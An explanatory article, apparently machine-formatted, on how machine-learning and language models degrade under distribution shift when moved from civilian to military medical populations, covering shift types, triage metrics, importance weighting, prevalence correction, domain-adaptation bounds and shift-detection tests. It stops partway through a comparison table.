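# Distribution shift when general AI models are used on specialized populations: military medicine and other cases

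## How military patients and users differ from the data models learn from

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is applied to. In medicine, the mismatch often arises because the patients differ. For example, a hospital may adopt a model trained at another hospital, but have older or sicker patients, or doctors who record things differently. The model's accuracy can then drop even though the model itself hasn't changed.

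The source population is the people or texts a model learned from. The target population is the people it will be used on or for, and a population shift is any difference between the two that can change how well the model works. Military medicine is a clear test case because medical models learn mostly from civilian patients, and large language models (the systems behind chatbots) learn mostly from internet text. In military use, the patient may be a 22-year-old with blast wounds and the user a medic who works under military rules.

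Training on soldiers' records instead is hard because there are few of them. The US Defense Department's trauma registry held 144,637 records from 106,819 patients in January 2022, according to the Joint Trauma System's *Registries* page. *It's Not Just About the Algorithm* (Donham, 2023) puts the whole registry at 0.017 gigabytes, against 570 gigabytes of training data for ChatGPT. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, since 0.017 gigabytes spread over 140,000 records is about 120 bytes each, roughly a line of typing, which can hardly cover everything the registry holds. Still, the registry is small by the standards of modern AI, and most developers start from civilian data because they have nothing else.

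### Three kinds of population shift

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by what changes and what stays the same. X stands for a model's inputs (age, blood pressure, the words of a question), and Y stands for the outcome or correct answer.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), stays the same. In *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model trained on adults and then used to make predictions for children.

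In prior shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes, but the inputs seen with each outcome, P(X|Y), stay the same. For example, a disease may be twice as common at one hospital as at another but cause the same symptoms at both. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and calls this kind of shift "label shift".

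Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input now implies a different outcome or correct answer. For example, when medical bodies redefined sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they changed the diagnostic criteria from signs of inflammation to signs of failing organs. Some patients who had counted as septic no longer did, even though their readings were the same.

Butler and colleagues judge that distribution shifts in healthcare usually combine more than one type. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* drops the requirement that P(Y|X) stay the same under covariate shift, because an unmeasured factor can change both the inputs and what they imply. For example, a pulse of 130 is alarming in a resting adult but ordinary in an infant, so a model moved from adults to children faces concept shift as well as covariate shift if its inputs include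 pulse but not age.

Identifying the type of shift correctly matters because different types need different remedies. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs differ and apply a standard correction for covariate shift, giving more weight to the training patients who resemble the new ones. This barely helps because the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

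### Five measures and 1,000 invented patients

Triage means sorting casualties by urgency. Suppose a triage model scores 1,000 injured civilians, 100 of whom need lifesaving treatment immediately. It assigns 200 people a 40% risk of needing that treatment and flags them as urgent, and assigns the other 800 a 2.5% risk.

| Model's output | Patients | Truly urgent | Not urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged urgent (predicted risk 40%) | 200 | 80 | 120 |
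| Not flagged (predicted risk 2.5%) | 800 | 20 | 780 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of urgent patients whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are urgent, here 80 of 200, or 40%. The other 60% of flagged patients are overtriage as defined in *Triage in major incidents* (Xu, Malik and colleagues, 2023). A missed patient may die from the delay, whereas heavy overtriage fills operating rooms with people who could have waited.

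Discrimination is how well the model ranks urgent patients above the rest, regardless of the exact probabilities it assigns them. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen urgent patient has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-urgent one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. In the table, the model ranks 69% of such pairs correctly and ties on 28%, so its AUROC is 0.83.

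A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match observed frequencies. Here they match exactly, since 80 of 200 is 40% and 20 of 800 is 2.5%. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had tested on 2 million patients. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, 0.771 and 0.776, but the second model overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the first, which was well calibrated, would have selected 110.

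The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between each patient's predicted risk and actual outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The invented model scores 0.068. A model that gave all 1,000 patients the same 10% risk would score 0.09, so the invented model does better than that baseline, but by less than its low score suggests. The baseline score depends on how common the outcome is. It is 0.25 when half the patients have the outcome and about 0.01 when one in a hundred does, so a Brier score of 0.05 would be good in the first group and very poor in the second.

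Suppose the same model is used in a field hospital where 400 of 1,000 casualties are urgent. Assume a pure prior shift, so that the model's inputs are distributed as before within the urgent and non-urgent groups. It flags 320 of the 400 urgent casualties and 80 of the other 600. Sensitivity is still 80% and the AUROC is still 0.83, while overtriage improves from 60% to 20%. But the predicted risks are now too low. Among flagged patients, the predicted risk was 40% but 80% are urgent. Among the 600 unflagged patients, the predicted risk was 2.5% but 80 of them, or 13%, are urgent. Anyone who checked only the AUROC would miss this error, and a medic who trusted the 2.5% would leave too many people waiting.

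Recalibration is an easy fix in that case, because it adjusts the output probabilities to the new population without changing the ranking. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that recalibration therefore cannot fix a model whose ranking has failed. To learn which problem they have, researchers need external validation, which tests the finished model on people from a different place, time or population than its training data.

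### Trauma registries and Tactical Combat Casualty Care

External validation for combat injuries usually uses a trauma registry, a database of selected facts about injured patients who meet set entry rules. The American registry covers the injury, diagnosis, treatment and outcome of military and civilian patients from the point of injury onward. The Joint Trauma System's *How to Request DoDTR Data* states that the registry "is not the patient record", and a researcher who needs more information may have to consult the patients' charts.

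Entry rules can create a population shift by themselves. Xu and colleagues used two British registries, one civilian and one military. The civilian registry included patients who stayed in hospital more than 72 hours, went to intensive care or died in hospital, but excluded those who died on the way. The military registry included every patient for whom a deployed hospital called out its trauma team. A soldier discharged the next morning could therefore appear in the military data, while a civilian with the same wound and length of stay would not appear in the civilian data. Some of the difference between soldiers and civilians in any such comparison comes from the registries' entry rules.

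The American registry's keepers also use its data to develop medical guidelines for the military, according to the Joint Trauma System's *About JTS* page. The page traces the registry to notes that Army nurses, medics and surgeons began to keep in Iraq and Afghanistan when they saw troops die of survivable wounds. The best known of the guidelines is Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC, also TC3), the US military's standard guidelines for treating casualties before they reach hospital. A standing committee within the Defense Health Agency updates them routinely, according to the Joint Trauma System's *Introduction to TCCC Study Guide*. Medics and ordinary troops who give first aid must follow them. They divide care into three phases: under fire, in the field once the immediate threat has eased, and during evacuation.

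### Injuries, demographics, vocabulary and norms

A specialized group can differ from a model's training data in at least four ways, and each tends to produce a different kind of shift.

The most obvious difference between military and civilian patients is in their injuries. Blasts had injured only 88 of the 135,282 civilians in the training data of Xu and colleagues, compared with about half of the military casualties on whom they later tested a model. This difference is mainly a covariate shift, since many of the military cases are of a kind that was rare in the training data. There can also be a prior shift if more of the casualties need immediate surgery. If the model has no input for the cause of injury, there may be a concept shift too, because the same pulse and blood pressure could go with worse internal damage after an explosion than after a fall.

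Differences in age and sex are easier to measure. *External Validation and Updating of a Statistical Civilian-Based Suicide Risk Model* (Ripperger, Kolli and colleagues, 2023) examined Navy records of 260,583 active-duty patients, of whom 79% were men and half were under 25. This is again mostly covariate shift, and a model that takes age and sex as inputs has some chance of handling it.

Military populations include both active-duty members and veterans, some of whom left the service decades ago. The Department of Veterans Affairs runs its own risk models for veterans. Rakhilin, Morris and colleagues (2025) report in *Opportunities for Artificial Intelligence in Operational Medicine* that veterans' risk of suicide is 57.3% higher than the general public's. Ripperger and colleagues note that active-duty members have historically had rates close to the public's, although theirs have risen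 faster since 2015. Using a suicide model built for veterans on serving troops therefore risks a prior shift. The records also differ in meaning. A diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder may hasten a sailor's exit from the service, so such diagnoses can become rarer in the active-duty population. Serving members also know that admitting suicidal thoughts could end their careers, so a "no" on their questionnaires is weaker evidence than a "no" from a civilian. This is concept shift, and it occurs even though the group looks on paper like any other healthy young adults.

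Differences in vocabulary affect language models most. Military records contain terms that are rare elsewhere, such as "Class VIII" for medical supplies and "DD Form 1380" for the card on which a medic writes up a casualty. One procedure can also have several names, and Donham lists three in common use for putting a tube into the chest. These are all examples of covariate shift, because the words are unfamiliar but their meaning is fixed. A glossary or some extra training text might be enough to correct for it.

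A familiar word with a second meaning is more likely to mislead than an unfamiliar one. In triage, an "expectant" patient has injuries incompatible with life, while in everyday English the term means a pregnant patient. This is concept shift, because the same input calls for a different answer, and nothing about the word itself would alert the model or its user. Butler and colleagues describe a similar civilian problem, in which models trained on Western medical data fail to adapt to local dialects and to other cultures' descriptions of symptoms.

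Concept shift is clearest in norms, the rules about what one ought to do. The archived program description *Tactical Combat Casualty Care* explains that the patient is the mission in an emergency department, but care is only part of the mission on the battlefield, where TCCC aims to treat the casualty, prevent further casualties and complete the mission. The first instruction for care under fire in the *Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) Guidelines* (2026) is therefore "Return fire and take cover", and the second is to expect the casualty to keep fighting if appropriate. Civilian trauma teams traditionally begin their examination with the airway, while TCCC begins with massive bleeding because hemorrhage causes most battlefield deaths (91% in the 2012 analysis on which StatPearls relies). A model that had learned civilian practice perfectly would give the wrong answer here, and training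 it on more civilian data would only increase its confidence in that answer.

Military norms also change. The 2026 guidelines changed the advice on airways and brain injury, so a model that learned from older editions is somewhat out of date. Donham describes a larger change: in the wars after 2001, the American military evacuated even lightly injured troops to limit their risk, but in a large war it would want many of them back in the fight. Records from Iraq and Afghanistan reflect the old practice. Donham would also let users adjust how much risk a triage algorithm accepts, so that commanders could conserve fighting strength at some added danger to the wounded. The right triage decision would then depend on the commander's choice, which isn't in the patient's data.

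### Build military models, or test civilian ones first?

In the autumn of 2023, Donham, an Army lieutenant colonel, argued in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a journal of the National Defense University Press, that the military "cannot rely on civilian medicine" to develop AI for combat casualties and has to create the capability itself. Planners expect an Army corps of 90,000 soldiers to suffer about 50,000 casualties in eight days of intense fighting, and the corps's own medical brigade has some 350 hospital beds. Civilian hospitals do not face that problem, so they have little reason to build tools for it. Donham wants the military to set up a dedicated team, a common data dictionary and sensors that record vital signs without manual entry before it develops algorithms. Donham also argues that the government should own the algorithms, because effective AI needs changes within hours or days and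 a contract amendment can take months.

The essay reports no test of a civilian model on military patients. Donham also concedes that the most important tool on the essay's list, a triage algorithm for mass casualties, would best come from civilian partners, who see many trauma patients. On this reading, the military must build the data system and the means of control, but the training patients could still be civilians. Rakhilin and colleagues describe a trauma-care project, sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, whose model learned from over 7,000 civilian patients of a medical evacuation service in Pittsburgh.

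Ripperger and colleagues argue instead that researchers should try existing models first, because developing, validating, replicating and deploying a new one is slow and expensive. If an existing model falls short, researchers can retrain it on local data or add local inputs, though testing a civilian suicide-risk model in the Navy left Ripperger and colleagues doubtful that retraining was always necessary. *External validation of the STUMBL score in a frontline military hospital* also supports trying existing models. It tested a civilian score for blunt chest injuries on 374 patients in Ukraine, most of them with blast wounds, and found an AUROC of 0.96. That result is less reliable than it looks, because 92% of the patients had the bad outcome, leaving only about 30 for comparison.

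Other military authors are closer to the second position, with reservations. Adirim and Madsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Military Health System*, think the military is behind civilian systems and should learn from them. Rakhilin and colleagues think tools trained in American hospitals could conceivably be used in field hospitals, but they insist on rigorous testing in any new setting.

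The two sides disagree less than their opening sentences suggest, partly because they have different patients in mind. Donham is thinking of forty wounded Marines with one corpsman, while Ripperger and colleagues are thinking of sailors at a clinic in Virginia. Which side is right may depend on the kind of shift. If an outcome is just more or less common among military patients, a civilian model may need only recalibration, but if the rules differ, someone has to supply the correct answers under military rules. Testing a model in either case requires military records that include outcomes, so Donham's data dictionary is useful even to people who would start from civilian models.

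## What theory says about moving a model to a new population

Each kind of shift changes a different part of P(X,Y), the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, which splits into two factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

Covariate shift applies when the outcome follows from the inputs. The distribution of inputs changes between populations, but the probability of each outcome given the inputs stays the same. Prior shift applies when the outcome produces the inputs, as when a disease produces symptoms. The disease becomes more or less common in the new population, but the distribution of symptoms stays the same among people who have it and among people who don't.

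| Kind of shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | P(Y) | P(X given Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | changes | same | usually changes | usually changes |
| Prior | usually changes | usually changes | changes | same |
| Concept, with the same inputs | same | changes | may change | usually changes |

A prior shift usually changes P(Y|X) too. In the invented field hospital, the risk among flagged patients rose from 40% to 80%. This change is easy to correct because it depends only on the new prevalence, unlike other changes in P(Y|X).

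### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, a civilian and a soldier with the same inputs have the same risk, but the mix of inputs differs between the two populations. Civilian records are still informative, so the natural remedy is to give some patients more weight than others.

The derivation takes two lines. Let L(x) be a model's average error on patients with inputs x. It is the same in both populations, because P(Y|X) is. The model's error in the target population is the sum of L(x) over all possible inputs, each weighted by how common it is there. Multiplying and dividing by P_source(x) gives:

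Target error = Σ P_target(x) × L(x) = Σ P_source(x) × w(x) × L(x), where w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

The right-hand side is a weighted average over source patients, whose outcomes the researcher already has. A developer can therefore train a model for soldiers on civilian data by multiplying each civilian's error by w(x), the importance weight. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) credits the approach to a 2000 paper by the statistician Shimodaira.

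The formula divides by P_source(x), so it fails if the source has no patients of a given kind. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the example of a training set without women, where reweighting the men cannot help. A source with almost no patients of that kind is riskier, because the calculation still runs but its result depends on a handful of people.

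*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri) showed that the weighted error is correct on average but that its reliability depends on the average squared weight. In the paper's simulations, learning succeeded fairly quickly when the source population's inputs had 0.75 times the target's spread, but at 0.3 times the spread the error stayed close to 50% even after 5,000 training points. When the source is much narrower than the target, a few points at its edge receive very large weights and largely determine which model the training selects.

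### How many patients are left after weighting

The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals n when all n patients have equal weights and is close to 1 when one patient has nearly all the weight. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) expresses it as a fraction of n and shows that a larger value gives a tighter guarantee on the model's error.

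For patients sorted into groups the formula becomes simple. Suppose a group makes up a share s of the source and t of the target. Each of its n × s patients gets the weight t/s, so the weights across all groups add up to n and their squares to n × Σ(t²/s). Therefore:

Effective sample size = n / Σ(t²/s)

The British registries that Xu and colleagues used give the actual share of patients in each category. The table sorts the 135,282 patients in the civilian training data first by type of wound and then by cause.

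| Group | Civilian patients | Civilian share (s) | Military share (t) | Weight per patient | t²/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetrating | 4,074 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 27 | 22.25 |
| Blunt | 131,208 | 97.0% | 18.3% | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| | | | | | |
| Blast | 88 | 0.07% | 49.1% | 755 | 370.6 |
| Shooting | 328 | 0.24% | 38.9% | 160 | 62.4 |
| All else | 134,866 | 99.7% | 12.0% | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Grouping the weighted civilians by type of wound gives an effective sample of about 6,070 patients (135,282 / 22.28). Grouping them by cause of injury gives only about 310 (135,282 / 433), and 88 people injured by blasts carry nearly half of the total weight. The military registry held 5,956 usable casualties, so the effective civilian sample is about as large as the registry under the first grouping and about a twentieth as large under the second.

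Choosing between the groupings is a medical question. The civilian data include 2,871 stabbings, which probably make up most of the penetrating wounds, so the first grouping would use stab wounds to represent gunshot and blast wounds. That is acceptable if, given the model's other inputs, a stabbing and a blast wound carry the same risk. Otherwise, the first grouping has the larger effective sample only because it ignores a difference that affects risk.

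Maia Polo and Vicente proved that, in the large-sample limit, adding an input cannot raise the effective sample size. A model that used both the type of wound and its cause would therefore have an effective sample size of at most about 310 patients. They recommend reducing the number of inputs before weighting. This helps only if the discarded inputs add little information about the outcome, because dropping an important one can turn a covariate shift into a concept shift.

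Another compromise is to shrink the weights towards 1 by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* describes this as a trade-off between correcting the shift and keeping the estimate stable. Taking the square root of each weight in the first grouping would raise the effective sample size from about 6,070 to about 45,000. But penetrating injuries would then make up only 27% of the weighted sample, compared with 81.7% in the target population, so most of the mismatch would remain.

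A high effective sample size therefore does not prove that the correction worked. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) reports a simulation in which the target population moved steadily away from the source. The effective sample size fell from 828 to 134 for one set of weights, but only from 899 to 644 for a second set. It stayed higher for the second set because the model behind those weights did not capture the shift. The second set's bias was four to seven times larger than the first set's, and at worst its confidence intervals contained the true answer only about 58% of the time.

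Weighting some training examples more heavily than others can have little lasting effect on a large neural network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the networks' answers early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned a language model to recognize paraphrases.

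The likely reason is that weights determine which training errors a model avoids when it cannot avoid them all, and a network large enough to fit every training example can avoid them all. L2 regularization, a penalty on large internal parameters, restored some of the effect, but the strength of the correction then depended on an unrelated setting that nobody knows how to choose for this purpose. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a theoretical explanation, and the small replication in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) agreed with the original finding. The problem matters less for a triage tool with three or four inputs, which is too simple to fit its training data perfectly.

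### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Prior shift has a neater remedy, which is easiest to derive with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 50% is odds of 1 and 10% is odds of 1/9. Bayes' rule splits a patient's odds into two parts:

P(Y=1|x) / P(Y=0|x) = [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] × [P(x|Y=1) / P(x|Y=0)]

The first bracket is the odds of the outcome before anyone has looked at the patient. The second measures how strongly the patient's inputs point to the outcome, and under prior shift it stays the same. Only the first bracket needs replacing:

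New odds = old odds × (target prevalence odds / source prevalence odds)

Suppose a model predicts a 50% risk for a patient in a population where the outcome has a prevalence of 10%, and a hospital uses the model where the prevalence is 30%. The prevalence odds rise from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 3.86. The patient's odds rise by the same factor, from 1 to 3.86, which is a probability of 3.86 / 4.86, or 79%.

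The same formula corrects the predictions in the invented field hospital. Prevalence there rose from 10% to 40%, which multiplies the odds by 6. A predicted risk of 40% becomes 80% and a predicted risk of 2.5% becomes 13%, matching the frequencies the field hospital would observe. Every patient's odds change by the same factor, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. In a logistic regression, the correction adds a constant to the intercept.

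The new prevalence may be unknown because outcomes in the target population haven't come in yet. An old method estimates it without those outcomes, using the share of patients the model flags. In its source population, the invented model flagged 80% of urgent patients and 13.3% of the others. In the field hospital, it flagged 400 of 1,000 casualties. If p is the unknown prevalence, then 0.80p + 0.133(1 − p) = 0.40, so p = 40%.

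Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed an alternative that uses the full predicted probabilities. It starts from the old prevalence, adjusts every prediction with the formula above, uses the average adjusted prediction as the new prevalence estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They trained a neural network on artificial data split equally between two classes, then tested it at prevalences from 10% to 90%. When the true prevalence was 10%, their method estimated 14.7% on average and the older method 18.1%. Adjusting the predictions with their estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved by adjusting with the true prevalence.

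Those test data met the assumption of prior shift by construction. Combat casualties probably don't, since an urgent soldier with blast wounds has different inputs from an urgent civilian who fell down the stairs. Both methods would still produce a prevalence estimate, and the calculation wouldn't show that it was wrong.

### The Ben-David bound

Importance weighting and the odds correction both require the user to know what kind of shift has occurred. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what one can guarantee with weaker assumptions. For any model h that comes from a set of possible models H, they proved:

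Target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d(source, target) + λ

Error here means the share of patients the model misclassifies. The source error is the easiest term to obtain, since the developer has outcomes for the source population.

The divergence d measures how different the two populations are, judged by the predictions of models in H. Any two models in H disagree on some fraction of source patients and some fraction of target patients. Half of d is the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs of models. Counting disagreements doesn't require knowing which model is right, so researchers can estimate d from unlabelled data, meaning patients' inputs without their outcomes. In practice they approximate it by training a classifier to tell source patients from target patients. If the best classifier does no better than chance, the divergence is small.

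The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single model in H can achieve. It is small if one model could serve both populations well, and large if the populations follow conflicting rules. For example, if the civilian protocol for a casualty starts with the airway and the military one with massive bleeding, a model with no input for whether the setting is civilian or military must be wrong in one of the two settings.

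The proof compares h with that best shared model, h*. The error of h in the target population is at most the error of h* there plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there. This disagreement rate is at most the disagreement rate in the source plus ½d. The disagreement rate in the source is at most the sum of the two models' source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors in the source and target.

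The bound guarantees almost nothing when applied to the British registries. Suppose H contains one model that flags only penetrating wounds, and flags all of them, and another that never flags anyone. They disagree on 3.0% of the civilians and 81.7% of the military casualties, so ½d is at least the difference, 0.787. Even for a model with a 10% error on civilians, the bound can't guarantee an error below about 89% on military casualties. The model could still do well, because the bound is only an upper limit on its error.

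Estimating d from a limited sample loosens the bound further, so the full theorem adds an allowance that grows with the VC dimension of H. This measure of complexity is the largest number of cases that models in H can sort into two classes in every possible way. For a modest VC dimension of 10, the allowance at 95% confidence is about 0.78 with 5,000 unlabelled patients from each population and 0.07 with a million from each. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (2023) points out that modern networks have VC dimensions large enough to make the bound meaningless, and that nobody can estimate λ without outcomes from the target population.

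*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no method can escape these terms without target outcomes, even under covariate shift. In its simplest example, the inputs are points on a line. Source points sit at odd-numbered positions and all belong to class 0, while target points sit at the even-numbered positions between them and all belong to class 1. The two sets are so intermixed that a simple model can barely separate them. Covariate shift also holds, but only because no position occurs in both sets. A simple model trained on the source will still be wrong on nearly every target point.

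The example is artificial, but it shows a weakness in the usual assumption that the same input implies the same outcome. When a model has many inputs, hardly any two patients match exactly, so the assumption is of little use unless similar patients also have similar outcomes. The same paper proves that when the available data can't distinguish two tasks, reweighting can make a model much better on one and much worse on the other.

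The bound also inspired a popular family of methods that transform the inputs until source and target look alike, while keeping the source error low. This shrinks the first two terms but does not control λ. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where this approach fails completely. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the upper half belongs to class 1. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the lower half belongs to class 1. A single model that puts everything from −0.5 to 1.5 in class 1 is perfect on both. Moving the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 makes both fill the range from 0 to 1. The inputs then match perfectly, but the upper half means class 1 in the source and class 0 in the target. Any model's two errors now add up to 100%, so improving it on the source makes it worse on the target.

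Zhao and colleagues saw a milder version of this with real images of handwritten digits and house numbers. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, even as source accuracy kept improving. Digit frequencies differed between the collections, and they proved that this difference alone sets a minimum combined error for any method that makes the inputs match. That minimum can be low. Their formula puts it at 4.6% for prevalences of 10% and 40%.

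### Concept shift is invisible without labels

Suppose 1,000 casualties reach a hospital and the hypothetical triage model flags 200 of them, as it did among civilians. The casualties may resemble the civilians, with 80 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others urgent. Or many may have blast injuries that leave pulse and blood pressure normal at first, so that only 20 of the flagged patients and 80 of the others are urgent.

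The model's AUROC is 0.83 in the first case and 0.5, no better than chance, in the second. But the patients' recorded inputs and the model's predictions are identical in both cases. Any statistic that uses only inputs and predictions therefore has the same value in both, however many patients it covers, and telling the cases apart requires data on outcomes.

Unlabelled data can show that the inputs have changed, but even then they leave the consequences open. When the model flags 400 of 1,000 casualties, there are again at least two explanations:

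| Explanation | Urgent among 400 flagged | Urgent among 600 others | Total urgent | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 160 | 15 | 175 | 60% |
| Prior shift | 320 | 80 | 400 | 20% |

The predicted risks are still correct under covariate shift, and recalibration would make them less accurate, but under prior shift they are far too low. The backwards calculation of prevalence gives 40% in both cases, which is wrong by more than half under covariate shift.

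Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an arbitrary model's accuracy on the target population can be worked out only under an assumption that determines P(Y|X) in the target, even if the source distribution and every target input are fully known. Covariate shift is one such assumption, provided the source covers every kind of target patient, and prior shift is another. The paper also showed that a method that is right under one of these two assumptions will be wrong under the other.

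They nevertheless built a practical estimator of accuracy. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the model's accuracy on the source. The share of target cases above the same threshold is then the predicted accuracy on the target. On standard image and text collections, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Many of those tests involve changes, such as blurring or redrawing a picture, that leave the correct label the same. In the two hospitals with 200 flagged patients, the method would give the same estimate for the working model and the useless one.

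Later work has looked for weaker assumptions under which unlabelled data still determine the target distribution. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) shows that they do if every outcome occurs in the target population and the distribution of inputs for each outcome changes only in a restricted mathematical form. But a hospital can't confirm from the same unlabelled data that these conditions hold. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) compares the situation to causal inference, where success often depends entirely on assumptions about things nobody can observe.

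*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes testable learning as a recent response to the impossibility results. In testable learning, an algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and must either return a model with low error or reject the target sample. This could stop a developer from using a civilian model on patients who look nothing like civilians. It cannot detect a pure concept shift, where the patients look the same but their outcomes differ, so any guarantee still needs an assumption about how outcomes in the two populations relate.

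A small number of outcomes can show whether a model works in a new population, which no amount of unlabelled data can do. In the two hospitals with 200 flagged patients, following up 50 of those patients would find about 20 urgent cases if the model worked and about 5 if it didn't, a difference too large to be due to chance.

Outcomes from the target population can also improve the model. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues studied training that gives weight α to error on a small labelled target sample and 1 − α to error on a large source sample. The distortion from using source patients is at most (1 − α) × (½d + λ). This limit shrinks as α rises, but relying more on the small target sample makes the result noisier. The best α depends on the size of each sample and how much the populations differ. In their tests on classifying opinions as positive or negative, well-chosen intermediate values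 of α beat using only the source, using only the target, and weighting every example equally.

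## Tests that detect a population shift before deployment

A hospital considering a civilian model usually has records of its own patients long before it has enough outcomes to measure the model's accuracy. Comparing those records with the source data takes little effort, but developers of clinical AI often skip this step, according to *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for the comparison.

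### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if the source and target records came from the same distribution. If that probability is below a threshold such as 5%, the test flags a shift. For a single input such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of patients below each age in the two populations and uses the largest difference. Testing 20 inputs at a 5% threshold would produce one false alarm on average even if no input had shifted, so a common precaution is to divide the threshold by the number of inputs.

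Testing one input at a time misses changes in how the inputs combine. Suppose half the patients in each population have a fast pulse and half have low blood pressure. In the source population, the patients with a fast pulse all have low blood pressure, while in the target population they all have normal blood pressure. Each input has the same distribution in both populations, but no target patient has the same combination of pulse and blood pressure as any source patient.

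Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the inputs at once. It uses a similarity score for each pair of patients, which is 1 if their inputs are identical and approaches 0 as they grow further apart:

MMD² = average similarity within the source + average similarity within the target − 2 × average similarity between source and target

When both populations have the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to 0. In the pulse example, let the similarity be 1 if two patients match on both inputs and 0 otherwise. The similarity averages 0.5 within each population and 0 between them, so MMD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1. To see whether a result could be due to chance, a researcher shuffles the patients at random between the two groups, recalculates MMD² and repeats this many times. The shift is statistically significant if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at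 least as large as the original.

### Classifiers that tell source from target

A classifier like the one that approximates the divergence in the Ben-David bound can also test for a population shift. The researcher mixes source and target records, trains the classifier on half of them to tell source from target, and tests it on the other half. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier found no usable difference between the two populations, and 1.0 means they don't overlap at all on the inputs it used.

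The British registries are an example of a large shift on this scale. A classifier that used only the type of wound would have an AUROC of 0.89, because penetrating wounds were much more common among the military casualties. One that used only the cause of injury would have an AUROC of 0.94. If the two samples are the same size, the classifier's predicted odds that a patient belongs to the target also estimate that patient's importance weight. An AUROC close to 1.0 is therefore a warning that weighting will leave a small effective sample.

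The AUROC measures how easily the classifier can tell the populations apart, but the differences it finds may have nothing to do with the model's task. A classifier can reach 1.0 by using a date format or a scanner's color balance, so checking which inputs it relied on is useful. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) also suggests having an expert label the records that the classifier most confidently assigns to the target population, then measuring the original model's accuracy on those records.

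### Detection rates in controlled experiments

Rabanser and colleagues also ran an early large comparison of these tests. Using collections of handwritten digits and small photographs, they added noise to the target images, rotated and zoomed them, or removed images of one class. They varied the strength of each change and the share of images affected, and set the tests to a 5% false-alarm rate.

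The most sensitive method compared the model's outputs, one class at a time. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 target images and 70% with 1,000. MMD on the raw pixels detected 28% and 55%, and the source-versus-target classifier 21% and 51%. The classifier did worst with few images, probably because it needs half of them for training. Detecting strong shifts about half the time took only 20 images, while weak ones took 10,000. Prior shift, created by removing images of one class, was especially hard to detect. The best method caught it 7% of the time with 200 images.

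*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compared eight tests on three datasets where the shift was known to reduce accuracy. The datasets contained heart-disease records from different hospitals, photographs gathered to imitate an older dataset, and tissue slides from different hospitals. The table gives the detection rates of five of the tests with 50 target records and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

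| Test | Heart records | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-versus-target classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |
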